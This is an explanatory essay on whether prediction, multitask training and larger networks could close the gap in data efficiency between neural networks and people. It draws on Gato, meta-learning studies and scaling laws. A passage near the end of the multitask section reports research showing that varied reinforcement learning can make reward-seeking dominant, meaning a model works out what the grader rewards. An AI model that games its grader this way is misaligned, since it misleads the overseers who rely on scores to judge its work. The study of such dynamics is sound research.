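The difference comes from how little feedback the hard puzzle gives. There are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 positions out of 64, and a network that has found 15 of the right ones still does no better than guessing. The easy puzzles split this search into four manageable ones, each with only 635,376 ways to choose four positions. Networks with two hidden layers also learned faster than networks with one, probably because they could solve the easy puzzles in one layer and combine the answers in the next.

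Michaud and colleagues call the puzzle "fairly contrived" and point out that a self-driving car doesn't need to read the internet. AlphaZero learned chess without learning anything else. So broad training is necessary for some narrow skills but not for all. Many language skills may require it, since *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* cites evidence that language models learn component tasks before the tasks that combine them.

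The researchers also tried to make a small model that specialised in the programming language Python. Cutting parts out of a general Llama model and retraining it on Python was more efficient than training a new model on Python from the start. Removing parts at random worked about as well as removing those that seemed least useful for Python, so the model's programming knowledge did not appear to be in one place. The result is tentative, because the researchers did not tune their training settings for each size of model. It suggests that some of what a model learns from other text helps with code, although the general model had already seen plenty of code too.

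### What the record to 2026 decides

OpenAI trained GPT-2 and the original GPT-3 only to predict the next token, yet both learned many other abilities, which is the clearest evidence that one prediction task can teach them. The sceptics' premise that a predictor stays narrow at any scale is therefore false for text. Their premise that networks learn more slowly than brains still holds, since both models needed far more text than any person reads.

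It is much harder to say how far prediction alone could go, because developers now train their leading models further on answers written by experts, text written by other models, and problems whose answers a program can check. One reviewer of Yudkowsky's essay remarked that by 2024 the limits of a model trained only to predict human text had become an academic question. In 2020 Branwen asked whether researchers would soon be discussing a giant model, trained on text, images and video, at the centre of a system that learned thousands of tasks by reinforcement. A note added to *The Scaling Hypothesis* in October 2025 reads "Roughly, yes". The forecast was impressive, but it described prediction combined with reinforcement learning, not prediction alone.

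Such a model still outputs a probability for every possible next token, and some people describe it as a next-token predictor with a few stages of training on top. Reinforcement learning, however, shifts these probabilities towards whatever has earned high scores, so they no longer estimate what a person would have written.

Some of a model's final abilities may owe more to reinforcement learning than to pretraining on text, even though pretraining comes first. Reinforcement learning needs a model that sometimes succeeds, and pretraining supplies those early successes. But a model that solves 1% of a set of problems can improve through reinforcement learning until it solves most of them, and then begin to solve harder problems that it could not have solved at all before. To separate the effects of the two methods, a developer would have to spend as much on a model trained purely by prediction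 as on a leading model trained by both, and a company that wants the most capable product has little reason to pay for that experiment.

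## Does training on many tasks bring breadth and faster learning?

Ordinary text contains many tasks by accident, but engineers can also choose a set of tasks and train one network on all of them, which is called multitask training. Supporters hope it will bring both breadth, where one network has many skills, and speed, where each new task takes less practice because of the tasks learned before it. Breadth doesn't guarantee speed, because a network might learn its thousandth skill as slowly as its first. A sceptic could then describe it as a thousand single-task predictors sharing one set of parameters.

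### Gato, one network for 604 tasks

DeepMind's Gato is a well-known test of breadth. In *A Generalist Agent*, Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022) trained one transformer with 1.2 billion parameters to play Atari video games, caption photographs, chat, move through simulated 3D worlds and stack blocks with a real robot arm. They turned all the data into tokens by cutting images into squares of 16 by 16 pixels, giving each button press a whole number, and rounding continuous readings from a robot's joints to one of 1,024 levels. Gato learned to predict the next token, and the loss included only words and actions. Its training was therefore as uniform as a language model's, and it avoided the format problem that prevents a chess network from outputting a Go move.

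Some tasks, such as two stacking tasks with the same blocks, look the same to a player who doesn't know the goal. Gato's researchers therefore began a quarter of its training sequences with part of another recording of the same task. When they tested Gato on games and robots, they usually gave it a successful demonstration first.

In the simulated tasks, Gato learned by copying specialist programs that had already learned the tasks by reinforcement learning. Reed and colleagues collected about 63 million recordings of the specialists' play. Gato's breadth therefore doesn't show that a network can learn many tasks quickly, because Gato relied on the specialists' slow learning.

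Gato scored above 50 on more than 450 of the 604 tasks, on a scale where 0 is random play and 100 is the specialist's score. It matched or beat the average person on 23 Atari games. Its replies in conversation were usually relevant but often superficial or wrong.

Nando de Freitas, one of Gato's creators, said on Twitter that "the game is over" and that only scale remained. Henney (2022), in *Scaling False Peaks*, replied that general intelligence may not come from adding up tasks. A small business can run on spreadsheets, but nobody builds a company the size of Amazon by making them bigger. Henney also pointed out that a person can play a new board game reasonably well after hearing the rules and trying a round or two. Mastery takes much longer, but he thought general intelligence is not about mastery.

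#### Did Gato learn new tasks faster?

Reed and colleagues tested this by leaving four tasks out of the training data. They then fine-tuned (trained further) a smaller version of Gato, with 364 million parameters, on a limited number of demonstrations of each missing task. For comparison, they also fine-tuned networks that had seen less varied data and trained one from random parameters.

| New task | Most useful earlier training | Effect of earlier training on images and text alone |
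|---|---|---|
| Swinging a pole upright on a cart | All the data, then similar tasks alone | No benefit |
| Assembling parts with a simulated robot arm | All the data, slightly ahead of similar tasks alone | Harmful |
| Collecting apples in a 3D world | Similar tasks alone were enough | Helpful |
| Boxing on Atari | None, since random parameters worked best | No benefit |

Much of the benefit came from training on similar tasks. Captioning photographs helped with the apple task, probably because its 3D world looks fairly natural, but nothing helped with the boxing game, whose graphics look unlike the other data. These results are much stronger evidence of transfer between related tasks than of a general gain in learning speed.

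A test on the real robot was more impressive. The researchers spent 2 hours and 45 minutes recording 500 demonstrations of stacking a blue block on a green one. After fine-tuning on these, Gato succeeded in 60% of attempts, while a network trained from scratch on the same demonstrations succeeded in 0.5%. But Gato had already trained on about 400,000 recordings, roughly 2,200 hours in total, of a red block being stacked on a blue one. A person who could already stack red on blue would only need to be told the new colors.

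Gato also showed little sign of learning new tasks in context. In early tests, showing it a demonstration of a new task made no significant difference. Its context held only 1,024 tokens, which in some games covered a few moments of play.

#### Later robots and game players

DeepMind followed Gato with *RoboCat* (2023), a model for robot arms. DeepMind trained it on 240 tasks with Gato's procedure, then fine-tuned it on 13 more, using 100 to 1,000 human demonstrations for each. The model could then practise a new task by itself and produce recordings for the next round of training. At the pace of Gato's block-stacking demonstrations, a person would need between half an hour and five and a half hours to record 100 to 1,000 demonstrations.

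Many later systems start from a network already trained on images and text. The robotics company Physical Intelligence built π0.5 this way in 2025 and trained it on recordings from several kinds of robot. It could tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data, though not reliably. Google DeepMind's SIMA 2, also from 2025, uses the Gemini language model to play 3D games, including some it was not trained on. Researchers at NVIDIA and several universities trained NitroGen (2026) on 40,000 hours of recorded play from more than 1,000 video games. After the same amount of practice on an unfamiliar game, a network that started from NitroGen succeeded up to 52% more often than one trained from scratch. Varied training therefore helps with new games, but networks still learn them far more slowly than people do.

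### How a network can learn to learn

Suppose a network trains on sequences of examples, each generated by one rule. The network can memorise a small set of rules, but if there are very many, it can do better by working out the rule from the early examples in a sequence and applying it to the later ones. Training lowers the loss at every position, so it favours parameters that let the network find the rule from as few examples as possible. Slow changes to the parameters can therefore produce a fast method of learning that works while the parameters stay fixed. Researchers call this meta-learning, or learning to learn, and it's a likely explanation for in-context learning in language models.

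#### From memorising to learning

*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) looked for the point at which a network stops memorising. Each task was a hidden list of eight weights. The network received eight numbers and had to predict their weighted sum, with some random noise added. It then saw the answer and tried again with new numbers and the same weights, for up to 16 examples.

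One good strategy is to memorise every list of weights used in training and average them, giving more influence to those that fit the examples so far:

influence of a list ∝ exp(−(sum of its squared errors) ÷ 2σ²)

Here σ² measures the size of the noise. This is Bayes' rule with a prior that allows only the training tasks. No strategy does better on those tasks, but this one fails on new ones. The alternative is ridge regression, a standard statistical method that can estimate any list of weights. It does slightly worse on the training tasks because it doesn't assume the answer is one of them.

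With up to about 64 training tasks, the network behaved like the memoriser. It did increasingly well on new tasks as the number grew, and the effect of more examples per task reversed between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. More examples made the network more like the memoriser below that threshold and more like ridge regression above it, where it solved new tasks almost as well as any method could. A smaller network had a threshold of only about 2,900 tasks. In general, adding layers raised the threshold, so a larger network may need more varied tasks before it stops memorising.

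This result casts some doubt on the sceptics' premise that a predictor learns only what its task rewards. Memorising the training tasks would have given the lowest possible training loss, yet networks trained on enough different tasks learned a method that scored slightly worse in training and also worked on new tasks. But learning quickly from examples took a lot of prior training. The main network trained on 128 million sequences before it could estimate eight weights from 16 examples, which a statistics program does with a single formula. The new tasks were also very similar to the training tasks, because every one was a weighted sum of eight numbers.

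Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022), in *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, found a similar change with images. They made thousands of tasks out of one collection of handwritten digits by scrambling the images and shuffling the labels in a different way for each task. As the number of tasks grew, the network went through three phases:

1. It memorised the tasks, and seeing examples did not improve its answers.
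2. It used the examples to recognise which training task it was facing, but could not learn new ones.
3. It learned new tasks from the examples, even when the images were of a different kind.

The network needed at least 8,192 tasks to reach the third phase. Kirsch and colleagues then gave it 99 labelled examples of a new task and had it label the hundredth image, where guessing would be right about 10% of the time. They compared it with a network trained the ordinary way, with one parameter update after each example.

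| Images | Network that had learned to learn | Ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, scrambled in a new way | 74% | 70% |
| Clothes | 62% | 51% |
| Handwritten Japanese characters | 53% | 38% |
| Photographs of animals and vehicles | 19% | 15% |
| Photographs of house numbers | 15% | 10% |

The network's learned method beat ordinary training when examples were few, although ordinary training would probably have improved with repeated passes through them. On photographs, both methods did badly and the advantage was small. Training on scrambled digits evidently helped the network learn to classify other simple images, but helped little with photographs.

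These experiments don't show how many tasks a general system would need. The thresholds depend on the network and the kind of task, and thousands of scrambled versions of the same digits vary much less than thousands of human jobs.

### An agent that adapts in minutes

*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team, 2023) applied the same idea to a much richer set of tasks. Its agent, AdA, acts in a simulated 3D world, which it sees from a first-person view. Each task has a goal and rules for what happens when objects touch. For example, when a yellow sphere touches a black cube, both might vanish and a purple cube appear. Some rules are hidden, so the agent has to experiment. The simulation can generate more than 10⁴⁰ different tasks.

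In training, AdA attempted each task up to six times in a row, for 10 to 40 seconds each. The world reset after each attempt, but AdA kept its memory of earlier ones. It could therefore score well by using the first attempts to learn how the world worked and the later ones to apply what it had learned. Most randomly generated tasks were too easy or too hard to be useful, so a program kept selecting tasks near the limit of AdA's ability.

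The team then tested AdA on hand-designed tasks that were not part of its training. Within minutes, and with its parameters fixed, AdA tried combinations of objects, found a solution and refined it. On 30 of these tasks, it adapted about as quickly as human players who had practised in the same world. Larger networks, longer memories and more varied training tasks all improved its ability to adapt.

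This is strong evidence that varied training can produce fast learning in a network. EMPA, the program that matched people on simple video games, needed its designers to build in the idea that contact between objects has regular effects. AdA apparently learned something similar from practice. But that practice was extensive. In the first four billion steps of training, AdA also learned from a smaller network that the team had trained beforehand. AdA takes in every fourth frame of a world that runs at 30 frames a second, so if each step is one observation, these steps alone come to:

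4 billion × 4 ÷ 30 ≈ 530 million seconds ≈ 17 years

The human players had many years of experience too, but very little of it was in this simulated world. They could also learn skills outside the simulation, such as cooking. AdA learns quickly across a vast number of tasks, but they all have the same physics and the same kinds of rules.

### Patterns that prepare a network for language

Practice might also help when the next task is quite different. Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, trained networks on moving patterns before training them on text. The patterns resemble Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid changes according to the state of its neighbours. Each grid had 12 by 12 cells, each in one of ten states. A small neural network with random parameters supplied the rule for the next step. Every sequence used a new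 rule, so a model could predict it well only by working out the rule from the earlier grids. The researchers also discarded the simplest patterns, those that the compression program gzip could shrink to half their size or less.

The models trained first on 164 million tokens of these patterns, then on ordinary text, mathematics or computer code. They reached the final performance of models that hadn't trained on the patterns 1.3 to 1.6 times as fast, even counting the time spent on the patterns. They also ended with 4 to 6% lower perplexity, a measure of prediction error equal to e raised to the power of the loss. This is a fall in loss of about 0.04 to 0.06 nats per token.

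In the largest experiment, a model with 3 billion parameters trained on 98 billion tokens of text. A 1.6-fold speed-up means that a model first trained on a small amount of meaningless patterns needed only about 61 billion tokens of text to do as well. The patterns worked better as preparation than 1.6 billion tokens of ordinary text. The gains on reasoning tests were less consistent. On one set of school mathematics problems, the share solved at least once in 32 tries rose only from 36.6% to 37.9%.

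Lee and colleagues traced most of the benefit to the attention layers, the parts of a transformer that look back over earlier tokens. This fits the idea that a network learns from the patterns a general habit of finding a rule in its input. Simpler patterns worked better when the network next trained on code, while more complex ones worked better for mathematics and web text. Training on nested brackets, which did not reliably help small networks with difficult grammar, improved text prediction less than training on the patterns did.

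A 1.6-fold speed-up is valuable to anyone who pays for training, but it's tiny compared with the gap between networks and children, which was, very roughly, more than a hundredfold for one rule of grammar.

Pretraining may also leave a network close to many skills it doesn't yet show. *Neural Thickets* (2026) reports that many parameter settings near those of a pretrained network make it a specialist in one of a wide variety of tasks. A program can therefore find specialists by making small random changes to the parameters, testing the results and combining the predictions of the best ones. This would be hopeless for any difficult task if the network started from random parameters.

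### When tasks interfere with each other

Training on one task can also damage another, because both use the same parameters. Suppose a network takes one small training step on task A. The effect on task B is approximately:

change in B's loss ≈ −step size × (slopes for A · slopes for B)

The dot means multiplying the two slopes for each parameter and adding the results. If training on either task would move the parameters in mostly the same direction, the sum is positive and B's loss falls, which is called transfer. If the two tasks would move them in opposite directions, B's loss rises, which is called interference. For a single parameter with a slope of 2 for A and −1 for B, a training step on A with a step size of 0.01 raises B's loss by 0.02. Training on a mixture of tasks moves the parameters toward a compromise, while training on one task after another can erase what the network learned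 first.

Tasks also compete for a network's capacity. Kirsch and colleagues trained a simple network that saw only one image at a time, so it could not learn from examples in its input. The number of tasks it could master grew roughly in proportion to its number of parameters. Their transformer no longer had this limit once it had learned to learn, because it used one general method instead of thousands of memorised answers.

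Training on many tasks can weaken a skill without erasing it. Henney wrote that Gato's success at Space Invaders did not displace its ability to chat. But when Reed and colleagues trained another network of the same size on Atari alone, it beat the average person on 44 games, compared with Gato's 23. Interference between tasks may explain some of the difference, but so may less practice, since under 10% of Gato's training examples came from those games. The researchers expected a larger Gato to do better, but they had kept it small so that it could control a robot in real time.

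Developers of language models now often train skills separately and combine them afterwards. *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (Lambert, 2026) describes a method used to train several recent models, including DeepSeek V4. Engineers start with one model and use reinforcement learning to train a specialist version of it for each field. They then train a single student model on its own answers, with guidance from the specialists. Gato is also a single network trained to copy specialists. Separate training avoids some interference and lets different teams work at the same time.

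### Does today's breadth come one skill at a time?

The best language models can do a wide range of work, but this breadth may come less from general learning ability than from the number of skills developers have paid to teach them. Patel makes this argument in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, drawing on job advertisements from Mercor and Surge, which supply AI developers with expert work. The two companies recruit people to turn old documents into polished Word files, lawyers to write realistic securities filings, and management consultants to write model market research. Each skill takes hundreds of experts, who also explain their reasoning. A person who needed this much teaching would spend decades on courses with hundreds of professors to learn how to format a document. Patel says the industry earns billions of dollars a year and will soon earn tens of billions.

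Andrew Ng, an AI researcher, gives a similar account in *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General*. Text from the public web made language models general, but once developers had used nearly all of it, further progress became laborious. To improve a model's knowledge of a narrow area of medicine or finance, they may have to find or generate a lot of suitable text, remove duplicates and poor material, and rephrase the rest. To teach it to use a web browser, they may have to build many simulated websites for practice. Ng notes that a model trained on the whole public web still had trouble using simple websites reliably, or adapting to some writing styles that many editors could manage.

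This practice has grown enormously. Lambert estimates that reinforcement learning for leading models uses about a million practice environments. The developers of one model, Beam, reported more than 100 million attempts over four weeks. Lambert also cites estimates that pretraining's share of Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined computing power fell from 67% in early 2024 to 7% in late 2026, while the share for later training rose from 5% to 55%.

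Patel finds further support in how quickly rival companies catch up. Freely available models trailed the best by only about four months, which Patel attributes to rivals collecting a leading model's answers and training on them. If secret training methods were the main source of progress, the leaders should have stayed well ahead. This suggests data matters a great deal, but it's weak evidence that each skill needs its own data. A rival that copies a model's answers also copies whatever general methods of reasoning they contain, and training methods can spread through publications and departing employees.

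The job advertisements have a different weakness as evidence, because developers pay for examples of skills their models lack and don't advertise for experts in skills the models have picked up from other training. Much of the paid work may also go into making models more reliable at things they already do fairly well. To measure transfer, developers would have to report how many examples the thousandth skill needed, compared with the tenth, to reach the same level of performance. Even if that number had fallen a hundredfold, the data industry could still be growing, because developers could be teaching more skills to a higher standard.

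Experts are also not always necessary. In *DR Tulu 2*, Chen, Faria and colleagues trained a model to answer difficult questions by searching for documents and reading them. Another AI system wrote the questions and the means of checking the answers, starting from a collection of documents and a few seeds. The researchers also replaced live web search with a stored collection of pages, which cut the waiting time for searches 233-fold. Their model, with 4 billion parameters, achieved the best results among open research agents on 9 of 10 tests, beating specialised agents nearly ten times its size. This weakens Patel's claim that each skill needs hundreds of human teachers. It weakens the wider objection less, because the model still needed a great deal of practice at research to become good at it.

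### Does practice in one field carry over to another?

If reinforcement learning taught general problem-solving, training on mathematics and programming should improve a model's work in fields where answers are hard to check. According to the analysis firm SemiAnalysis, reinforcement learning worked best where a program could verify the answer, and reasoning models struggled to improve elsewhere. This would be consistent with limited transfer, though some improvement may have gone undetected, because small gains are much harder to measure in essay writing than in solving equations.

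Some kinds of behaviour do carry over to situations outside the training. OpenAI researchers reported in 2026 that training a model to show good traits, such as truthfulness and openness about its uncertainty, in realistic situations also improved its behaviour on several other tests. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, repeated the experiment with models that anyone can download. They trained one of these, GPT-OSS-20B, for 100 rounds, each with 32 situations and 16 attempts at each situation, or 51,200 attempts in all. Its behaviour improved in fields left out of the training, and it became harder to talk into playing a harmful character. The same method had much weaker effects on two newer models. They suspect that their training examples were not good enough for those models, which also had less room to improve.

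A trait such as truthfulness transfers unusually easily between fields because it requires much the same behavior in medicine as in law, while professional skill depends more on details that differ between fields. These results therefore show that reinforcement learning can have broad effects, but not that a model trained on contracts will learn accounting faster.

More varied training should increase such effects. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, gives a mathematical account of why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments. If a developer spreads a million attempts evenly over ten environments, a trick that works in only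 one of them has up to 100,000 chances to earn a reward. With 10,000 environments, the trick has only 100 chances, while a strategy that works everywhere still has a million. The advantage depends on whether strengthening the strategy in one environment also makes the model more likely to use it in the others.

In the experiments with weighted sums and scrambled digits, memorising also became less worthwhile as the number of tasks grew. This gives supporters of scaling a reason to expect that training in a million practice environments will teach a network something more general than a separate solution to each.

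But a strategy that works everywhere may not be one the developer wants. Checking one's work helps in almost any environment, but so does working out what the grader will reward, which is known as reward-seeking. *Physics of RL* studies reward-seeking in a simplified mathematical model. In that model, enough variety in the training tasks makes reward-seeking dominant by the end of training, even if it is very rare at the start. The rarer it is at first, the more variety this takes, and the threshold is close to a straight line when both quantities are plotted on logarithmic scales. A model that has learned to seek reward might adapt quickly to any new task with a grader but be less dependable on the many tasks without one.

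## Would a much larger network need much less data?

A human brain has roughly 100 to 150 trillion synapses. AI companies rarely publish the sizes of their largest models, but outside estimates range from about 5 to 10 trillion parameters. If a synapse is roughly equivalent to a parameter, the brain is 10 to 30 times larger. Larger networks also tend to learn more from each example, so their loss falls faster during training. People might therefore learn quickly just because their brains are big, and developers could close the gap by building bigger networks.

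Nobody knows how many parameters a synapse is worth. In 2021 David Beniaguev and colleagues needed an artificial network of five to eight layers to imitate a detailed simulation of a single neuron from the cortex, which suggests that one parameter per synapse is too few. But much of that detail may not matter for what the neuron contributes to thinking. By contrast, Branwen notes in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* that GPT-3 has less than a five-hundredth as many parameters as the brain has synapses, yet it doesn't seem to know or do as little as that ratio implies. People can also recover remarkably well from losing half the brain in early childhood, so many synapses may be spare.

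### How much data extra size can save

The best-known scaling law comes from DeepMind. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They fitted this formula to the results:

loss = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will say next. A/N^a is the extra loss due to the network's limited size, and B/D^b is the extra loss due to limited training text. The fitted constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28, with the loss in nats per token.

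Adding parameters shrinks only the size term. Even an infinitely large network would still have the full data term, so extra parameters can replace only a limited amount of text.

To calculate the limit, suppose that a developer starts with a compute-optimal network, which has the lowest possible loss for a given amount of computing. Training takes about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so on a fixed budget, a network that is 1% larger has to train on about 1% less text. At the optimum, a small swap of this kind leaves the loss unchanged, which means that:

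a × A/N^a = b × B/D^b

The size term is therefore b/a times the data term, and together they come to (1 + b/a) × B/D^b. An infinitely large network has no size term, so it can reach the same loss with a smaller amount of text, D′:

B/D′^b = (1 + b/a) × B/D^b

D/D′ = (1 + b/a)^(1/b)

With the constants from 2022, this is 1.82^3.57, or about 8.5. *The data black hole at the center of AI* rounds it to 10.

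The original constants were inaccurate. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered the results of 240 of the training runs from a published graph and found that the formula fitted them poorly. The DeepMind researchers confirmed that their fitting program had stopped too early. The corrected exponents are 0.3478 for size and 0.3658 for data, which lower the maximum saving to a factor of about 7. DeepMind's practical advice to increase parameters and text in equal proportion has held up, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) confirmed it again.

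A finite increase in size saves less data. By either set of constants, a 20-fold increase from 5 trillion to 100 trillion parameters would cut the text needed by a little over a factor of four.

Many networks are not compute-optimal, however, and for some of them the limit is much higher. Developers often train a small network for far longer than the optimum because a small network is cheaper to run. Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter, compared with an optimum of about 20. Its size therefore limits its performance more than its data does. According to the formula, an infinitely large network could match its loss with about 55 times less text using the original constants, or about 170 times less using the corrected ones. For the version with 405 billion parameters, which was trained on about as much text, an infinitely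 large network would need only 5 to 11 times less. These figures are rough because 15 trillion tokens is 30 times more than in any run used to fit the formula.

### Do the constants matter?

Patel remarks that the result would not change with different constants. In fact, it depends heavily on the exponents. If the two are equal, the formula simplifies to 2^(1/b):

| Both exponents | Most that extra size can reduce the data needed |
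|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 times |
| 0.34 | About 8 times |
| 0.2 | 32 times |
| 0.1 | About 1,000 times |
| 0.05 | About 1 million times |

When the exponent is small, the loss hardly depends on the amount of text. Halving the text raises the data term by 21% when b is 0.28, but by only 7% when b is 0.1. With a small b, a network large enough to eliminate the size term could therefore be trained on far less text without its loss rising above where it started. Patel puts people's advantage at between thousands and millions of times, so with exponents of 0.1, a much larger network could close a gap at the lower end of that range.

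Measured exponents are usually larger than this. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, fitted scaling laws to two large collections of training runs, one of them their own. They argue that the DeepMind formula is wrong to treat size and data as independent, and they add one more constant, k:

loss = (A/N^a + B/D^b)^k + E

Setting k to 1 gives back the original formula, but their main fits put k between 0.31 and 0.45. Adding k does not change the limit on how much data a larger network can save, because two networks with the same sum inside the brackets still have the same loss. With their exponents, the limit is a saving of about 3 to 14 times, whether or not the formula includes k.

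So Patel's conclusion holds for language models as researchers have measured them, but it depends on the measured exponents as well as the form of the equation. Those exponents are somewhat uncertain. Michaud and colleagues reported an exponent of only 0.083 for the Pythia models. Using it for both terms would give a saving of about 4,000 times, although their theory does not use the same equation. The estimated exponents also depend on E, the part of the loss that no network can remove. Nobody has trained a network long enough to observe E directly, and a lower estimate of E can go with smaller exponents.

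A 7- or 8-fold saving in data is negligible against the 50,000-fold gap in raw word counts, but less so against the gaps found in more careful comparisons of people and networks. The gap for turning statements into questions, for example, was very roughly a hundredfold. If the saving, which was measured by loss, carried over to that skill, network size could account for a substantial part of the difference.

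### A network the size of a brain

The formula can also estimate how well a brain-sized network would predict text after training on about as much language as a person hears and reads in childhood. The table compares this network with Chinchilla, the model that Hoffmann and colleagues trained to test their advice.

| | Brain-sized network | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 100 trillion | 70 billion |
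| Training tokens | 200 million | 1.4 trillion |
| Unavoidable loss | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| Loss due to limited size | 0.007 | 0.083 |
| Loss due to limited text | 1.95 | 0.16 |
| Total | 3.64 | 1.94 |

At a loss of 3.64, the network is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 38 equally likely tokens, compared with 7 for Chinchilla. A compute-optimal network with about 70 million parameters would do as well as the brain-sized one if it trained on 1.7 billion tokens. The corrected constants give similar losses, 3.74 for the brain-sized network and 1.97 for Chinchilla.

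Nearly all of the brain-sized network's avoidable loss comes from its lack of training text. With 1 trillion parameters instead of 100 trillion, its loss would rise only from 3.64 to 3.67. If the brain learned language as these networks do, most of its size would barely improve how well it predicted words.

Chinchilla is good evidence that size cannot replace data. DeepMind had earlier trained Gopher, which had four times as many parameters as Chinchilla, on 300 billion tokens. Training Chinchilla took about the same amount of computing, and it beat Gopher on a wide range of tests.

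The brain calculation is much weaker evidence, because it applies the formula far outside the range of the experiments behind it. The network is more than 6,000 times larger than any that DeepMind used in the fit, and it is trained on 1/25 of the smallest amount of text in the fit. It has 500,000 parameters per token, whereas ordinary networks have many tokens per parameter. Besiroglu and colleagues found that the formula failed for networks with very few tokens per parameter. Five of the runs they recovered had fewer than 0.4, and some of these had losses up to 70% higher than other runs that used similar computing power. Videau and colleagues also found that the formula's errors grew where size and data were most out of balance. In their data, extra parameters lowered the loss more when the network also had more text. Both results suggest that a real brain-sized network, trained in the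 ordinary way, would have a loss even higher than 3.64.

However, the formula describes networks trained on each passage only once. People can reread a passage or think about it for days, and developers can train a network on the same text many times.

A brain-sized network with a high loss might also have learned valuable skills, since people predict text worse than GPT-2-large does. If the formula holds, the calculation shows that such a network would predict text badly, but not how quickly it would learn to reason or use a tool.

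### How much can a network get from the same text?

For years, developers had little reason to train on less text because they could collect more of it, but that is changing. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) cite estimates that the computing power used for pretraining grows fourfold each year, while the text on the web grows by only 3%.

The simplest way to get by with less text is to train on it repeatedly. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff et al., 2023) found that training on the same text up to four times lowers the loss almost as much as training on an equal amount of new text. Further repetition helps less and less, and eventually the network overfits, meaning that it memorises its training text and gets worse at predicting other text.

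Kim and colleagues investigated how good a model a developer could train with unlimited computing power but only 200 million tokens of web text. A person encounters about that many words in childhood, so their experiments test the size hypothesis much more directly than the brain calculation does.

With standard settings, making the network larger soon stopped helping. Even when the researchers chose the best number of repetitions for each size, a network with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. The best loss was 3.75.

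The researchers then used much stronger weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly towards zero at each training step. This makes it harder for a network to keep the large parameters it would need to memorise isolated details. The largest networks did best with about 30 times the usual amount, going over the text eight times. Now the loss kept falling as the networks grew:

loss = 0.05/N^1.02 + 3.43, with N in billions

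The formula gives a loss of about 3.47 for 1.4 billion parameters and 3.43 for 100 trillion, so making the network 70,000 times larger would lower the loss by only about 0.04 on this amount of text. The fit uses just four network sizes, from 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters, so it could be badly wrong for a brain-sized network. But the experiments give no sign that size alone would make up for the missing text.

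Training several networks worked better than enlarging one. The researchers trained copies of a network that started from different random parameters and read the text in different orders, then combined their predictions. Together, three networks of 300 million parameters each did better than the predicted limit for a single network of any size. This may be because one network tends to rely on a few useful clues in the text, while separately trained networks rely on different ones.

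| Method, with 200 million tokens | Loss | Saving in text |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 3.75 | None |
| Strong weight decay, infinitely large network | 3.43 | 2.3 times |
| Many infinitely large networks combined | 3.17 | 5.2 times |

The last two rows are extrapolations. The best combination the researchers trained, five networks with 1.4 billion parameters each, reduced the data needed by a factor of 3.75. They found similar savings when they repeated the experiments with up to 1.6 billion tokens. The best combination also scored 9% higher on average than the best standard model on three tests of science and everyday physical knowledge.

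Kim and colleagues report a much larger saving, 17.5 times, for teaching mathematics to a Llama model that already had ordinary pretraining. After training on 4 billion tokens, a combination of eight models averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests, while a single model trained on 73 billion tokens averaged 39.2%. Some of this saving came from better settings. The model trained on 73 billion tokens used the settings of an earlier project. For a single model trained on 4 billion tokens, updating the parameters more often alone raised the score from 30.6% to 34.5%.

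#### Rewriting a collection

A developer can also generate new text from old. Zitong Yang and colleagues described one way of doing this in *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining* (2025):

1. A program finds pairs of documents in the collection that deal with similar things.
2. A language model trains to write one document of each pair when given the other.
3. The trained model writes new documents based on the whole collection, and the developer mixes them into the training text.

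Ordinary pretraining treats each document separately. In this method, the model has to learn what two documents have in common, and it might then turn a news report on a subject into a tutorial on it. In tests with networks of 3 and 6 billion parameters, the method achieved up to about 60% of the improvement in question answering that came from 20 times as much original text. Each doubling of a collection tends to bring a similar gain. If the gains are equal, 60% of the benefit of a 20-fold increase is equivalent to having about 20^0.6, or 6, times as much text, not 12 times.

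Researchers have also kept looking for better ways to prepare a network before it reads any text. In *Structural priors for data-efficient language learning*, Veitsman, Mayer Martins and colleagues (2026) trained small networks on piano music, artificial grammars or simple evolving patterns, and then on Chinese, Dutch and English. The best networks reached the usual loss with about 60% of the usual number of tokens, including those used in preparation. But they did no better overall on language tests, and preparing a network with English Wikipedia lowered the loss far more than preparing it with any of the other materials.

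Apart from the mathematics result, these methods reduce the data needed by factors of about 2 to 6. Some of them probably work for the same reason, so a developer who combined them could not expect the savings to multiply. They also need more computing power, which is acceptable if text is scarcer. Together with prior knowledge, savings of this size could close much of a hundredfold gap, but very little of a 50,000-fold one.

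### Branwen's oversized network

Branwen has proposed a more radical use of size. He suggests that larger networks may not have learned like people because their training encourages memorising. Language models remember whole pages and still make simple mistakes, while people forget most of what they read but often grasp the general idea. Branwen suspects that these differences are connected, because when a network can lower its loss by memorising, training does little to make it learn the underlying rule.

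The proposal draws on an effect called grokking. In some experiments, a small network learning arithmetic first memorised all its training examples and failed on new ones. When training continued for much longer, the network sometimes began to solve the new ones. It had replaced its memorised answers with a general method. Strong weight decay made this change more likely.

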